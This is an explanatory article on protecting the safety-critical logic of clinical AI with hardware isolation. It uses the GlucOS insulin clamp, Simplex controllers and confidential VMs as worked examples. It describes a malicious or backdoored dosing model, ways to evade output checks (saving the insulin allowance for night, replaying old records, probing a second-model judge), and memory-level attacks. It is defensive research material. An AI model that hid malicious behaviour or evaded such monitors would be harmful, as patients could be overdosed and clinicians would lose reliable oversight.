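# Hardware-Enforced Trust for the Safety-Critical Logic of Clinical AI Systems

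## Where a clinical AI's output can be altered, and by whom

Clinical AI systems use machine learning to help diagnose or treat patients. Some propose drug doses, some mark suspected disease on scans, and some give clinicians written advice. They run on ordinary computers, and an attacker who breaks into one may be able to change the system's output. Hardware-enforced trust is meant to limit that damage by using the processor, or a separate chip, to protect a few decisive steps so that they still run as intended when the software around them does not.

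Those steps are the system's safety-critical logic, the code or circuit whose failure could by itself lead to patient harm. Code that enforces a maximum insulin dose is a typical example. The AI model may fall outside this logic if its output goes through a safety check, a small component that limits or replaces the output before it takes effect. How well hardware can protect the logic depends a good deal on where the logic runs, so it helps to consider two quite different systems, an insulin pump at home whose doses an AI model proposes and a cloud model that reads hospital scans.

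### From the glucose sensor to the pump motor

People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin and have to inject it. An automated insulin delivery system does this with a pump, guided by a glucose sensor under the skin. Too much insulin can kill within hours and too little within days, and insulin can't be removed once the pump has delivered it, as Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) point out in *GlucOS*. They built a delivery system with security as a main design goal and tried it with seven people. The pump example here follows their design.

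Every five minutes the sensor sends a new reading to a controller, which is a program on a phone or on a small computer in the pump. The controller combines the reading with recent glucose levels and a record of past doses, because insulin can take up to six hours to absorb fully and some of the last dose may still be working. A model then predicts future glucose levels and proposes a delivery rate for the next 30 minutes. A safety check compares the proposed rate with a simpler calculation and lowers it if it is too high. The pump driver, which is software that translates the decision into low-level commands, sends them to the pump, and the motor pushes insulin under the skin without a clinician reviewing the dose first.

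The example is realistic, though still early. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomized trials of AI-assisted insulin dosing. In one, a neural network that needed only 11 kilobytes of storage set insulin doses for six adults during a week of ordinary life. So small and short a trial shows little beyond feasibility, but a model that small could plausibly run inside the pump.

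### From the scanner to the clinician's screen

The scan reader has a longer path that crosses more organizations. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a system in which CT scanners send their images to the hospital's picture archive. The archive forwards each study to an AI server in the cloud, which examines the images and selects the algorithms to run. The algorithms produce overlays that mark findings on the images and a structured report that holds the findings as data. The overlays go back to the archive, where a radiologist reviews them. The structured report goes through a message router to the reporting software, and a dictation macro inserts it into the radiologist's text.

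Other hospitals route the data differently. *An Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Integrated into the Clinical Workflow*, on detecting bleeding in the brain, describes a gateway inside the hospital that strips the patient's identity from the images, encrypts them and sends them through a private network tunnel to a company's data center in Hamburg. The encryption protects the images only while they travel, because the AI engine in the data center has to work on readable data, on a machine the hospital does not own. The result returns to the archive as a PDF. By contrast, the study protocol *Artificial intelligence to improve the detection and risk stratification*, on blood clots in the lungs, places the software that receives and sorts the scans on a server in the hospital.

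Altered software could change the output at any stage:

| Stage | Insulin pump | Scan reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or scanner | Report a false glucose level | Change the image before it reaches the archive |
| Preprocessing | Drop past doses from the record, so that the controller underestimates active insulin | Send the study to the wrong algorithm, or attach it to the wrong patient |
| Model | Propose any dose at all | Miss a hemorrhage, or report one that is not there |
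| Check before use | Raise the dose limit or skip the check | Hide or redraw the overlay that the radiologist reviews |
| Network and drivers | Add, drop, change or repeat pump commands | Change the structured report on its way to the reporting software |
| Pump or screen | Run the motor for longer than the command requires | Display something other than the stored result |

A dose limit gives little protection if software that runs after it can rewrite the command. Venugopalan and colleagues therefore also inspect the traffic that the driver sends to the pump. The scan reader has a similar weak point because it returns its results by two routes, as a structured report and as an image overlay. If someone alters only the report, the overlay stays correct, and the radiologist has to notice that the two disagree.

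An attacker can sometimes change the output without touching any software. Venugopalan and colleagues give the example of a restaurant meal with carefully chosen amounts of carbohydrate, which alters the glucose readings so that they push the model toward a bad dose. Hardware that protects the model's code would still let the bad prediction through, so only a limit on the dose helps in this case.

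### Wrong, stale, late or leaked

*Security Challenges For Medical Devices*, a review in Communications of the ACM, distinguishes safety, which protects the patient from the device, from security, which protects the device from its surroundings. According to the review, a security problem becomes a safety problem when an attacker takes control of a device and harms the patient.

An attacker might break any of four properties. Integrity means that nobody has altered code, data or outputs without authorization. Freshness means that data read back is the latest version written. Availability means that the safety-critical logic runs when needed and finishes on time. Confidentiality means that only authorized people and programs can read the data.

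Freshness is probably the least familiar property, and it is easy to overlook because stale data can pass an integrity test. Suppose an attacker records a genuine, digitally signed glucose reading after a large lunch and replays it at three in the morning. The signature is still valid, so the pump gives insulin for a high that ended twelve hours ago. An old copy of the dosing record does similar harm less noticeably, because it omits the insulin given at dinner and the controller may give more. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), recommends protecting potentially harmful commands against replay, for instance with a number that is valid for only one message.

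The harm from a late output is harder to judge because it depends on which output is late. Each pump command in the *GlucOS* design sets the rate for 30 minutes, so a single missed cycle usually matters little, but losing a command to stop insulin while glucose is falling could matter a great deal. A correct hemorrhage alert from the scan reader is of little use if it arrives after the patient has gone home. The FDA guidance counts delay in diagnosis or treatment as a route to patient harm and lists availability among the security objectives for devices, including those that contain AI or depend on cloud services.

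The same guidance generally does not regard the loss of confidential health information as a direct impact on safety and effectiveness. That loss matters to patients, and privacy law covers it. But reading a patient's dosing history does not change the next dose, whereas an overdose can cause a seizure or death the same night. The important exception is a secret that gives control of a device, such as the key that authenticates pump commands. An attacker who obtains that key can issue commands, and one who obtains a credential that works on many devices could harm many patients at once.

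### Four attackers

Remote malware arrives over a network, in an infected file, or inside a model that the user downloaded. It starts as an ordinary program with limited rights. An attacker who forges radio commands to a pump also belongs in this category, because they never touch the device. *Security Challenges For Medical Devices* reports a demonstration of this attack at distances of up to 150 feet.

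An attacker who controls the host has much more power. The host is the computer that runs the protected code, including its operating system, its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware) and its hypervisor (the software that divides one machine into several virtual ones). For the scan reader, this attacker might be a cloud administrator or an outsider with the administrator's password. For the pump, it is more likely to be malware that has exploited a flaw in the phone's operating system to take it over.

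Physical access lets an attacker open the case, attach probes or plug in hardware. A thief or a repair technician could do this, as could anyone in the household if a pump is used at home. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, lists monitoring the connection to memory and plugging a device into a port among the attacks that protected processors should resist. It excludes long, invasive work on the chip itself. The FDA guidance recommends that manufacturers disable or restrict test ports and put tamper-evident seals on enclosures. A seal helps reveal afterward that someone opened the device, but does not prevent them from opening it.

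An attacker in the supply chain acts before the hospital or patient receives the equipment, whether at the chip designer, in the factory, at a firmware vendor or in transit. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022) lists counterfeiting, tampering and the replacement of hardware or firmware with malicious versions among the risks. The Consortium's scope includes crude changes such as an added debugging port, but excludes attacks during chip manufacture or when the maker generates or loads the chip's keys.

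### Why a software check fails when the operating system does

Venugopalan and colleagues designed their check to withstand a model that proposes arbitrary doses and a driver that sends arbitrary commands. They also used formal methods to prove that key functions are correct. But they assume that the operating system, the sensor and its driver, and the pump hardware are free of attacks, so their guarantee does not cover an attacker who controls the host. They describe the remaining problems as important but complementary, which is reasonable for work on architecture and algorithms.

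A computer keeps programs apart by giving each one virtual memory addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations using page tables. The tables also record whether a program may read, write or execute each piece of memory. The operating system writes the tables, and the processor enforces them. Bartock and colleagues explain that an attacker who can change the tables can redirect an address that a program is using to contents of the attacker's choice, or create a second, writable route to memory that was supposed to be read-only.

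Through a writable route, an attacker can change a limit of 2 units in the dose check to 20, or redirect the check's address to code that approves everything. The attacker may not even need to alter the check, because the operating system, which carries data in and out of it, can supply a false glucose level, change the command after approval, or never give the check any processor time. None of these attacks requires a bug in the check. The mathematical proof still holds for the code as written, but the processor may no longer be running that code, or may be running it on false data.

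According to the Consortium, "Security is only as strong as the layers below it." A second program to watch the first would depend on the same operating system. Moving the check into firmware helps only until someone compromises the firmware. Bartock and colleagues warn that an attacker who does this can most likely get around firmware-based controls in the same way.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes hardware, firmware and software in the TCB. For a check that runs as an ordinary program, the TCB contains the check, the whole operating system, the firmware and the processor. The check may be only a few dozen lines long, but this provides little protection if millions of other lines of code can override it. Most of the mechanisms below remove that other code from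 the TCB.

### The hardware building blocks

A root of trust is the hardware component, usually one that holds a key, from which all other checks start. No component beneath it can verify it, which is why one definition under NIST's *roots of trust* is "a starting point that is implicitly trusted." Bartock and colleagues advise keeping it as small as possible. They also note that a root of trust that nobody can modify resists tampering but can't be patched if it contains a mistake.

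With secure boot, each stage of start-up verifies the digital signature of the next before running it, from the first firmware to the operating system. This stops a pump from starting with software that the manufacturer never signed, but an attacker can still exploit a flaw in signed software once it is running. An old release with a known flaw still carries a valid signature, so the FDA guidance recommends blocking a return to earlier versions unless safety absolutely requires it.

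A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. The dose check or the scan model can run inside it, with the host outside. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that TEEs encrypt data before storing it in memory and decrypt it only for computation. It presents this as ensuring integrity as well as secrecy, which is somewhat too strong as a general claim. The Consortium requires a TEE to give some assurance of integrity for code and data, but acknowledges that protection against tampering and the replay of old data varies between chip designs. It also says that current TEEs don't address attacks on availability. A host that cannot read or rewrite the dose check may still be able to prevent it from running, which is a serious gap for a pump.

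The remaining option is to take the rule out of software. An FPGA, or field-programmable gate array, is a chip whose circuits are set by a configuration file loaded after manufacture. Engineers can build a dose limit as a circuit between the controller and the pump motor, with no operating system underneath it. The configuration file then needs protection, because anyone who can replace it can change the limit. An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, has its circuits fixed at manufacture for one purpose, so there is no configuration file for malware to replace. The manufacturer cannot change the circuits either, so correcting a wrong dose limit requires replacing the chip.

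## A small safety check that limits the AI model

Hardware can keep an AI model from being altered, but an unaltered model can still propose a fatal dose. Its training data may have left out some situation, or its supplier may have hidden malicious behavior in it, which a trusted execution environment (TEE) would protect along with the rest of the model.

Dosing software is also hard to verify because of its size. Venugopalan and colleagues give the example of OpenAPS, an open-source insulin delivery system. Its core dosing function has 1,192 lines of code, 63 inputs and settings, and 90 branches, even though it uses hand-written rules and no neural network. Their own code for limiting doses has 25 lines. A person can read it in a few minutes, a theorem prover can check it, and it should fit on almost any protected hardware. It can also stay the same when the user switches to a different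 model.

Venugopalan and colleagues call their check a reference monitor, an idea they trace to a 1972 planning study by James Anderson. A reference monitor is a component that every request must pass through, that nobody can tamper with, and that is small enough to analyze completely. A programmer can keep the monitor small, but the machine it runs on determines whether commands can bypass it and whether an attacker can rewrite it. Hardware protection is mainly a way to prevent both.

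### Two controllers and a rule for choosing between them

When a monitor rejects a pump command, something else has to set the dose. The usual solution is the Simplex pattern, which Lui Sha set out in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes it as switching between a high-assurance subsystem and a high-performance one. The Boeing 777 has an arrangement of this kind, with a sophisticated flight controller for normal use and a simpler one as a backup.

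*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes three components. A high-performance controller *P* may be complex and adaptive, and carries no guarantee. A high-assurance controller *A* keeps the system safe, possibly at some cost in performance. A decision module looks at the state of the system, *x*, and at the action that *P* proposes. The command *u* that reaches the equipment is then:

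*u* = *P*(*x*) if the decision module accepts it, and *u* = *A*(*x*) otherwise.

*A* does not have to do everything that *P* does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes an action, but whether that action takes effect depends on the assurance mechanism. For an insulin pump, *A* could be a simple formula that handles meals rather poorly, as long as it does not give the patient an overdose.

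The decision module is the difficult part. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers have to design the switching rule for each use case. The rule has to hand over control while *A* can still recover. In some systems, the module can calculate in advance which states a command might lead to and reject the command if any is dangerous.

Insulin absorbs slowly, so if a rule switched controllers only after glucose had fallen too low, several units would already be under the skin, and the safe controller could only stop adding more. A useful rule for a pump has to limit the insulin before its effect appears in the sensor readings.

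### How GlucOS limits the predictive model

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin mostly to absorb the glucose from food, so any two correct dosing algorithms should deliver about the same total over a full cycle of digestion and absorption. The timing differs, because a good predictive model delivers insulin earlier, before the meal shows up in the readings. Venugopalan and colleagues therefore designed the GlucOS rule to let the predictive model run ahead of a simpler one, but only by a fixed amount.

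The simpler model, which they call the reactive safe model, is a PID controller, a standard feedback formula that responds to the measured error. Using only the sensor readings and the pump's dosing record, it calculates how much insulin the person needs and how much is still active. The predictive model in their tests is a neural network that anticipates the rise in glucose from meals. Only the reactive model belongs to the trusted computing base.

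At each new glucose reading, both models independently propose a rate for the next 30 minutes. GlucOS then adds up how far the predictive model's doses have departed from the reactive model's over the past three hours. If the predictive model is within its allowance, its command goes to the pump. If not, GlucOS reduces the command until it fits. In symbols, the rule comes to:

*r* = *s* + clamp(*d* × (*m* − *s*), *L* − *H*, *U* − *H*) / *d*

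- *r* is the rate that GlucOS sends on, in units of insulin per hour.
- *m* is the predictive model's proposed rate and *s* is the reactive model's.
- *d* is the length of the command, half an hour.
- *H* is the net extra insulin, in units, that the predictive model has delivered over the past three hours compared with the reactive model.
- *U* and *L* are the upper and lower allowances, in units.
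- clamp(*a*, low, high) returns *a* if it lies between the two limits and the nearer limit if it does not.

Venugopalan and colleagues set *U* at three hours' worth of background insulin, the steady supply a person needs even without eating because the body constantly produces glucose. If the predictive model doses for a meal that never comes, this glucose should use up the extra insulin over the next three hours. They also describe a lower limit, which stops a model from withholding insulin indefinitely, but give no figure for it.

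The basal rate, meaning the continuous delivery rate, also cannot be negative or exceed the maximum in the user's settings. It drops to zero if the current or predicted glucose level is at or below a shut-off threshold.

Unlike the classic Simplex switch, the clamp can deliver a rate between the two proposals. An intermediate rate seems well suited to insulin, because half of a reasonable advance dose is still useful.

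### A malicious model against the clamp

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a person needs 1 unit of background insulin per hour, so *U* is 3 units. Their glucose is steady and the reactive model proposes 1 unit per hour throughout. A malicious predictive model proposes 10.

At the first reading, *H* is zero. The malicious command would deliver 0.5 × (10 − 1) = 4.5 extra units over half an hour, but the allowance is 3 units, so the clamp limits the rate to 1 + 3/0.5 = 7 units per hour. Five minutes later, the pump has delivered half a unit more than it would have at the reactive model's rate, so the allowance falls to 2.5 units and the maximum rate to 6 units per hour.

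| Minutes since the attack began | Extra insulin delivered, *H* (units) | Allowance left (units) | Permitted rate (units per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 2.08 | 5.2 |
| 30 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 2.66 | 0.34 | 1.7 |
| 120 | 2.96 | 0.04 | 1.1 |

Each five-minute cycle uses up a sixth of what is left, because each command covers 30 minutes. The extra insulin approaches 3 units but never exceeds it. Without the clamp, it would have reached 18 units after two hours. If the phone disconnects just after the first command, the pump runs at 7 units per hour for the full half hour and delivers exactly 3 extra units, so the limit still holds.

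After three hours, the earliest extra doses leave the window and the model regains some allowance. But by then the reactive model would have cut its proposed dose, possibly to zero, in response to the active insulin, so the total should not keep rising.

Three extra units can still be dangerous. If one unit lowers this person's glucose by an illustrative 50 mg/dl, three units with nothing to offset them would lower it by 150, which is more than a healthy starting level that might be 120. Withholding background insulin offsets the extra units, but only gradually. Venugopalan and colleagues accept in their first preprint that a wrong prediction could cause low glucose in the worst case. The clamp limits the overdose, but the patient may still have to eat sugar.

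The pump itself can enforce a second limit. *Security, extensibility, and redundancy in the Metabolic Operating System* (King, 2024) describes a predecessor of GlucOS that configures the pump with a maximum rate of four times the background rate. In the example, this would hold delivery at 4 units per hour for the first 35 minutes, after which the clamp becomes the tighter limit. King's system adjusts the rate instead of giving automatic one-off doses, partly because setting the same rate twice does no harm, while giving the same dose twice doubles it. When a temporary rate expires, the pump returns to the background rate on its own.

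### What the proof and the tests cover

The evidence for GlucOS comes from a formal proof, simulations and a small deployment. Venugopalan and colleagues posted a first preprint in June 2024 and a much revised version in October 2025, and the differences affect how much readers can rely on the results.

The proof uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against stated conditions. GlucOS is an iPhone app written in Swift, and no tool automatically translates Swift into Dafny. In the 2025 version, Venugopalan and colleagues describe copying the Swift code into Dafny by hand, line by line, and running unit tests on both copies. They verified 31 conditions across eight functions and found nine bugs. Seven involved invalid parameters, such as a negative dose, and none was in the core algorithms.

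This is good evidence that the clamping rule does what its designers intended, but weaker evidence about the app on the phone, because the proof applies to the Dafny copy and people vouch that the copy matches the app's code. The 25 lines are also part of a trusted app of about 5,100 lines, most of which nobody has proved correct.

The attack tests used 21 virtual patients in a simulator that the FDA has approved. One malicious model proposed ten times the insulin that the ordinary predictive model would have given, and another proposed a tenth. The tests measured the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dl, which the American Diabetes Association recommends keeping at 70% or more. The underdosing averages below come from the first preprint.

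| Dosing in the simulator | Average time in range |
|---|---|
| Predictive model alone | 88.44% |
| Predictive model with the clamp | 86.84% |
| Reactive model alone | 82.48% |
| Ten times the insulin, no clamp | 0% |
| Ten times the insulin, with the clamp | 78.22% |
| One tenth of the insulin, no clamp | 23.32% |
| One tenth of the insulin, with the clamp | 73.89% |

The clamp lowers time in range by less than two percentage points when the model hasn't been compromised. Under an overdosing attack that would certainly be fatal without the clamp, the virtual patients still spend 78% of the day in range, only about four points less than with the reactive model alone. However, the main aim of GlucOS is to prevent low glucose, and time in range doesn't show whether the remaining 22% was spent too high or too low. Venugopalan and colleagues plot the readings of three virtual patients but give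 no average for time below range under the clamped attack. They also tested only extreme attacks, and say that subtler ones are possible. An attacker who knew the clamp's rule might save the whole insulin allowance until the patient falls asleep.

Six of the seven people in the deployment did not receive insulin through GlucOS. The first preprint by Venugopalan and colleagues reports on a single user, whom they call Bob. The 2025 version adds the other six, all students, who used only an alert feature that extrapolates the last 20 minutes of readings and warns of low glucose up to 15 minutes ahead. Their time in low glucose fell from 2.7% to 1.6% over two months, but there was no control group.

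Starting in November 2023, Bob spent 67 days on the reactive model and then a week on the neural network with the clamp. His time in range rose from 96.35% to 97.22%, and his time in low glucose fell from 0.67% to zero. One week from one person can't establish that the predictive model is better, and the trial included no attacks on his pump. A more useful result is that the check overrode the AI model often enough to determine much of the dosing. The two models issued the same command 33.0% of the time, GlucOS used the predictive model's command 39.9% of the time, and it used the reactive model's for the remaining 27.1%. By July 2025 Bob had replaced the neural network with a rule-based model without having to change the check.

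Two further defenses cover failures the clamp misses. One checks that the messages the driver sends to the pump match the commands GlucOS issued. To test it, Venugopalan and colleagues attached a real pump to a stuffed animal and altered the driver to add, drop and change commands. The check caught every manipulation and raised no false alarms during a week of Bob's normal use.

The other defense, called the biological invariant, stops automatic delivery if glucose falls much further than the insulin should have made it fall. The threshold is a gap of 30 mg/dl over 30 minutes, adjusted for sensor and pump error. The invariant guards against a reactive model whose settings no longer fit the patient, for example during exercise, when the same insulin has a stronger effect. In 90 days of Bob's data, the invariant failed 9.0% of the time, but never for longer than 65 minutes. If it fails for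 more than two hours, GlucOS alerts the user and switches to manual dosing.

### What the check takes for granted

GlucOS assumes a trustworthy platform, and the protection in the worked example depends on that assumption. According to the first preprint, iOS, the iPhone's operating system, does not let an app start separate processes in the usual way. The untrusted model therefore runs inside the same app as the check, and the rules of the Swift language keep them apart. An attacker who gets around those rules could rewrite the allowance. Isolated execution in hardware would give the check a boundary that does not depend on the language or the operating system.

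The dosing record also needs protection, because *H* comes from it and the proof assumes that the file system returns correct data. If an attacker restores an old copy before every cycle, one in which *H* is zero, the permitted rate stays at 7 units per hour and the patient receives 6 extra units every hour, even though the 25 lines run correctly. So the check needs storage that guarantees freshness, or it has to keep the running total inside the protected hardware.

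The proof also assumes that no other software sends one-off dose commands to the pump. This requires keeping the key that authenticates pump commands where only the check can use it.

False sensor readings are harder to deal with. Both models work from the same glucose values, so if an attacker reports a level of 300 when the true level is 100, both will propose more insulin. The clamp limits only the difference between their proposals, and that difference may be small. The biological invariant would probably not help either, because GlucOS takes no action when glucose is higher than calculated, which normally means the person has eaten. Hardware can prove that a reading came from a particular sensor and was not altered on the way, but not that the reading was correct.

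A maximum rate inside the pump does not depend on the sensor, which is a good reason to have one even though it is looser than the clamp. At four times the background rate, the patient in the example would receive 3 extra units per hour, or 9 in the time that the clamp allows 3. The maximum protects against a compromised phone only if the phone cannot raise it, and it would need a separate limit on one-off doses. Engineers can also put a rule of this kind, or a complete Simplex arrangement, into an FPGA.

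The clinician still has to check some assumptions. The proof assumes that the allowance suits the patient, and a TEE will protect a background rate even if it is wrong. King leaves attacks on availability out of scope but sets the pump to return to its background rate if commands stop arriving. This fallback is tolerable for a pump because insulin acts over hours, but other devices have much tighter deadlines.

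### Scans and free text

The GlucOS rule works because a dose is a number, a simple formula can produce a tolerable one, and the body can absorb a modest error over a few hours. None of this applies to reading a scan. No short formula finds a hemorrhage in a CT image, so there is no reactive model to compare the AI model with. It is also unclear which answer is safer. Too much insulin is more urgently dangerous than too little, but a missed hemorrhage and a false one can both lead to harm, and there is no intermediate answer for a check to choose.

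A small check on the scan reader could still enforce rules about form and consistency. It might require that the patient identifier in the result match the one in the scan, that the study went to an algorithm meant for that part of the body, that any measurement be physically possible, and that the overlay and the structured report describe the same finding. These rules would catch swapped patients and a report altered on the way to the radiologist, but not a compromised model that returns a correctly formatted, consistent "no hemorrhage" for a patient who is bleeding.

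Free-text advice is even harder to check. A check can compare a drug dose with a limit, but extracting the dose from a sentence requires interpreting language. "Take two now and repeat if the pain returns" has no definite daily total. One way around this is to make the model fill in a fixed record, with fields for the drug, dose and frequency, and to let only the record take effect. *ADMITBench* (2026) takes this approach to advice from language models in industry. The model proposes an action record, and an independent evaluator decides whether it is eligible and reports the first test it failed. ADMITBench is a benchmark and explicitly does not claim the formal guarantees of a verified Simplex system. In medicine, a fixed record also means that a doubt or caution that fits no field will either go unchecked or be lost.

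A developer could instead have a second AI model judge the first one's output. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which concerns changes that AI agents propose to cloud infrastructure, contrasts such checks on meaning with conventional safety shields, which enforce formal constraints on a system's state. A check on meaning can use an equally strict gate, but its assurance stays "probabilistic and calibration-dependent."

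Suppose a scan reader produces 1,000 results, of which 10 are wrong, and a second model catches 8 of those but also flags 5% of the correct ones. Radiologists then review about 58 cases, and 2 errors go undetected. These rates apply to ordinary mistakes. An attacker who can try different alterations will look for the kind that the second model misses, and might make the rate of undetected errors far higher. Hardware could ensure that the second model runs unaltered, but would not make it better at catching errors.

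When GlucOS rejects a bad command, it substitutes a reasonable one in the same five-minute cycle. But a check on scans or text has no verified alternative to substitute, so it can only withhold the result or escalate it to a person.

If the check withholds a hemorrhage alert, the scan waits in the normal queue, and the patient loses the earlier reading the system was installed to provide. That may be acceptable while the hospital has enough radiologists to read every scan promptly, but less so once it relies on the AI. Withholding also makes an easier attack possible, because someone who can't forge a result may be able to damage every result slightly so that the check rejects them all.

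Escalation keeps the result available but takes clinicians' attention. Even among the six people who used the GlucOS alerts for their own diabetes, five changed the default settings, which Venugopalan and colleagues describe as a balance between security and alert fatigue. A radiologist who finds that 50 of 58 warnings are false may start to dismiss them quickly, including the 8 that are correct.

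A small protected check is worth having for the scan reader, then, but it cannot take over the model's safety-critical role. The model and the software that prepares its images and delivers its results stay in the trusted computing base. Protecting them requires much larger isolated environments than 25 lines of dosing code would need.

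## Isolated execution inside a processor

The practical way to protect the scan reader's model and all the software around it on a rented server is to run them in a confidential virtual machine, which is isolated as a whole inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel provides this on its Xeon server processors through Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD provides it on its EPYC processors through SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). An older Intel design, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), isolates only part of a program, which Intel calls an enclave.

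The cloud company still runs the server. Its hypervisor starts and stops the virtual machine and allocates memory and processor time to it, but should no longer be able to read or change what is inside. This example assumes that the AI model runs on the processor itself, because a GPU is outside the processor's isolation and needs its own protection.

### Loading the scan reader

Under TDX, the hypervisor cannot set up the virtual machine alone. It has to go through the TDX module, a program that Intel signs and that runs in a processor mode closed to the hypervisor. Starting the scan reader takes roughly four steps:

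1. The hypervisor requests a new virtual machine, and the module assigns it an encryption key that only the processor holds.
2. The hypervisor offers pages of memory, usually 4 kilobytes each, and the module loads the first software into them.
3. The module computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash that identifies the software it has loaded.
4. The virtual machine starts, and the hospital requests an attestation, which is a signed statement of the measurement. If the measurement is the expected one, the hospital sends the keys that unlock the model and the scans.

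The hypervisor supplies the software in the second step and can alter it. TDX does not prevent this, but an altered version has a different measurement, so the hospital can withhold its keys. The software should also contain no secrets when it arrives. Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, makes the same point about SGX, where a program receives its secrets only after it has proved its identity.

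SEV-SNP follows a similar sequence with different components. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) explains that a small security processor on the AMD chip manages the keys and signs the attestation report.

### Keeping the hypervisor from swapping pages

A virtual machine uses two sets of page tables. The operating system inside it uses the first set to translate each program's addresses into guest addresses, which it treats as physical memory. The second set translates guest addresses into locations in the server's actual memory, and on an ordinary server the hypervisor writes that set.

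Suppose guest page 20 holds the score above which the scan reader reports a hemorrhage, and guest page 35 holds unrelated numbers. A hostile hypervisor could point guest page 20 at the memory location that holds page 35. Encryption would not prevent this, because both pages belong to the same virtual machine and decrypt with the same key. The scan reader would read the wrong number as its threshold. AMD's first version of SEV kept memory secret but had no defense against this kind of tampering.

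TDX removes the second set of tables from the hypervisor's control. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes how the processor encrypts these secure page tables with the virtual machine's own key, and only the TDX module manages them. The hypervisor can ask the module to add or remove a page, but it cannot edit an entry.

SEV-SNP lets the hypervisor manage the page tables, but the processor checks the resulting mappings. It keeps a reverse map table with an entry for every physical page, which records the page's owner and the guest address where it belongs. If the hypervisor maps guest page 20 to a physical page whose entry lists guest page 35, the processor refuses the access. It also refuses if the entry lists a different owner.

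Other rules stop the hypervisor from bypassing the tables by using a physical address directly. In TDX, some bits of each physical address select the encryption key, and software outside the protected mode cannot form a valid address that selects a virtual machine's private key. The processor also stores an ownership bit with each line of memory, the 64-byte unit that moves between processor and memory. According to Intel's technical paper on memory protection (2026), if the hypervisor reads a private line, it gets a fixed pattern instead of the data or even the ciphertext. If it overwrites the line, the write succeeds but clears the ownership bit, and when the virtual machine next reads the line, the processor returns the fixed pattern with an error mark.

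So the hypervisor can destroy the hemorrhage threshold but cannot replace it with a chosen value. The scan reader should then fail visibly instead of returning a false report, which is safer as long as someone notices the failure and reads the scan.

### How an enclave differs

With SGX, a developer picks out the sensitive part of a program, and the processor puts it in an enclave, a reserved region of memory that other software cannot access. The enclave contains no operating system, so the host's operating system still schedules the program and handles its files and network connections.

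The processor's access checks separate one enclave from another. Encryption only protects data that has left the chip. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021) stress in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* that encryption does not separate enclaves, since all enclaves on a machine share a key.

An enclave would suit the 25 lines of dosing code from GlucOS. The trusted computing base would be those lines, some supporting code and the processor. An enclave would suit the scan reader much less well, because its developers would have to divide a large program and adapt it to run without ordinary system services. A confidential virtual machine runs existing software with few changes, but its entire operating system becomes part of the trusted computing base.

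### Encryption on the way to memory

Data inside the processor stays readable, and the access checks protect it there. When a line leaves for the memory chips, the processor encrypts it with AES-XTS, a standard method that handles the line as four blocks of 16 bytes. For each block:

*C* = AES(*K*₁, *P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*, with *T* = AES(*K*₂, *a*) ⊗ α<sup>*j*</sup>

- *P* is the original block and *C* is the encrypted one.
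- *K*₁ and *K*₂ are secret keys.
- *a* is the physical address of the line, and *j* is the block's position in it, from 0 to 3.
- *T*, called the tweak, makes the result depend on the location. Multiplying by α<sup>*j*</sup> gives each of the four blocks a different tweak.
- ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ.

A toy version with four-bit blocks shows the consequence. Let 0000 mean "no hemorrhage" and 0001 mean "hemorrhage." Suppose the tweak at address A is 0110, and AES with the first key turns 0110 into 0011. To store "no hemorrhage" at address A, the processor computes 0000 ⊕ 0110 = 0110, encrypts the result with AES to get 0011, and stores 0011 ⊕ 0110 = 0101. The values in the other rows below are also arbitrary.

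| Time | Address | Result stored | Original block | Encrypted block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A | No hemorrhage | 0000 | 0101 |
| 9:05 | A | Hemorrhage | 0001 | 1010 |
| 9:10 | A | No hemorrhage | 0000 | 0101 |
| 9:10 | B | No hemorrhage | 0000 | 1011 |

The formula contains the keys, the location and the data, but nothing that changes with time, so the same result at address A always produces 0101 until the machine gets new keys. Someone watching the memory connection could learn that 0101 means "no hemorrhage" without breaking AES. Real blocks are 16 bytes long and repeat only if all 16 bytes repeat, but Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges that researchers with a probe on the memory connection have built a dictionary of such matches.

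Intel suggests that programmers add random bytes to blocks that can take only a few values. Adding the bytes once just makes the dictionary larger, so the program has to change them at every write, which uses extra storage.

### Why an old copy still passes

The table also shows an attack on integrity. At 9:06, an attacker with access to the memory connection puts 0101 back at address A. The processor decrypts it correctly and reads "no hemorrhage," although the scan reader stored "hemorrhage" a minute earlier. Encryption keeps the data secret and ties it to its location but does not provide freshness, the guarantee that the processor reads the last value stored there.

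An authentication code, a short keyed checksum, on each line of memory would catch a random change but not the replacement of a line with an older copy, because the attacker can copy the old code along with the old data. A version number that goes up with each write has the same problem if it is also stored in memory. The processor therefore needs to keep some data on the chip, where the attacker cannot reach it but there is little room.

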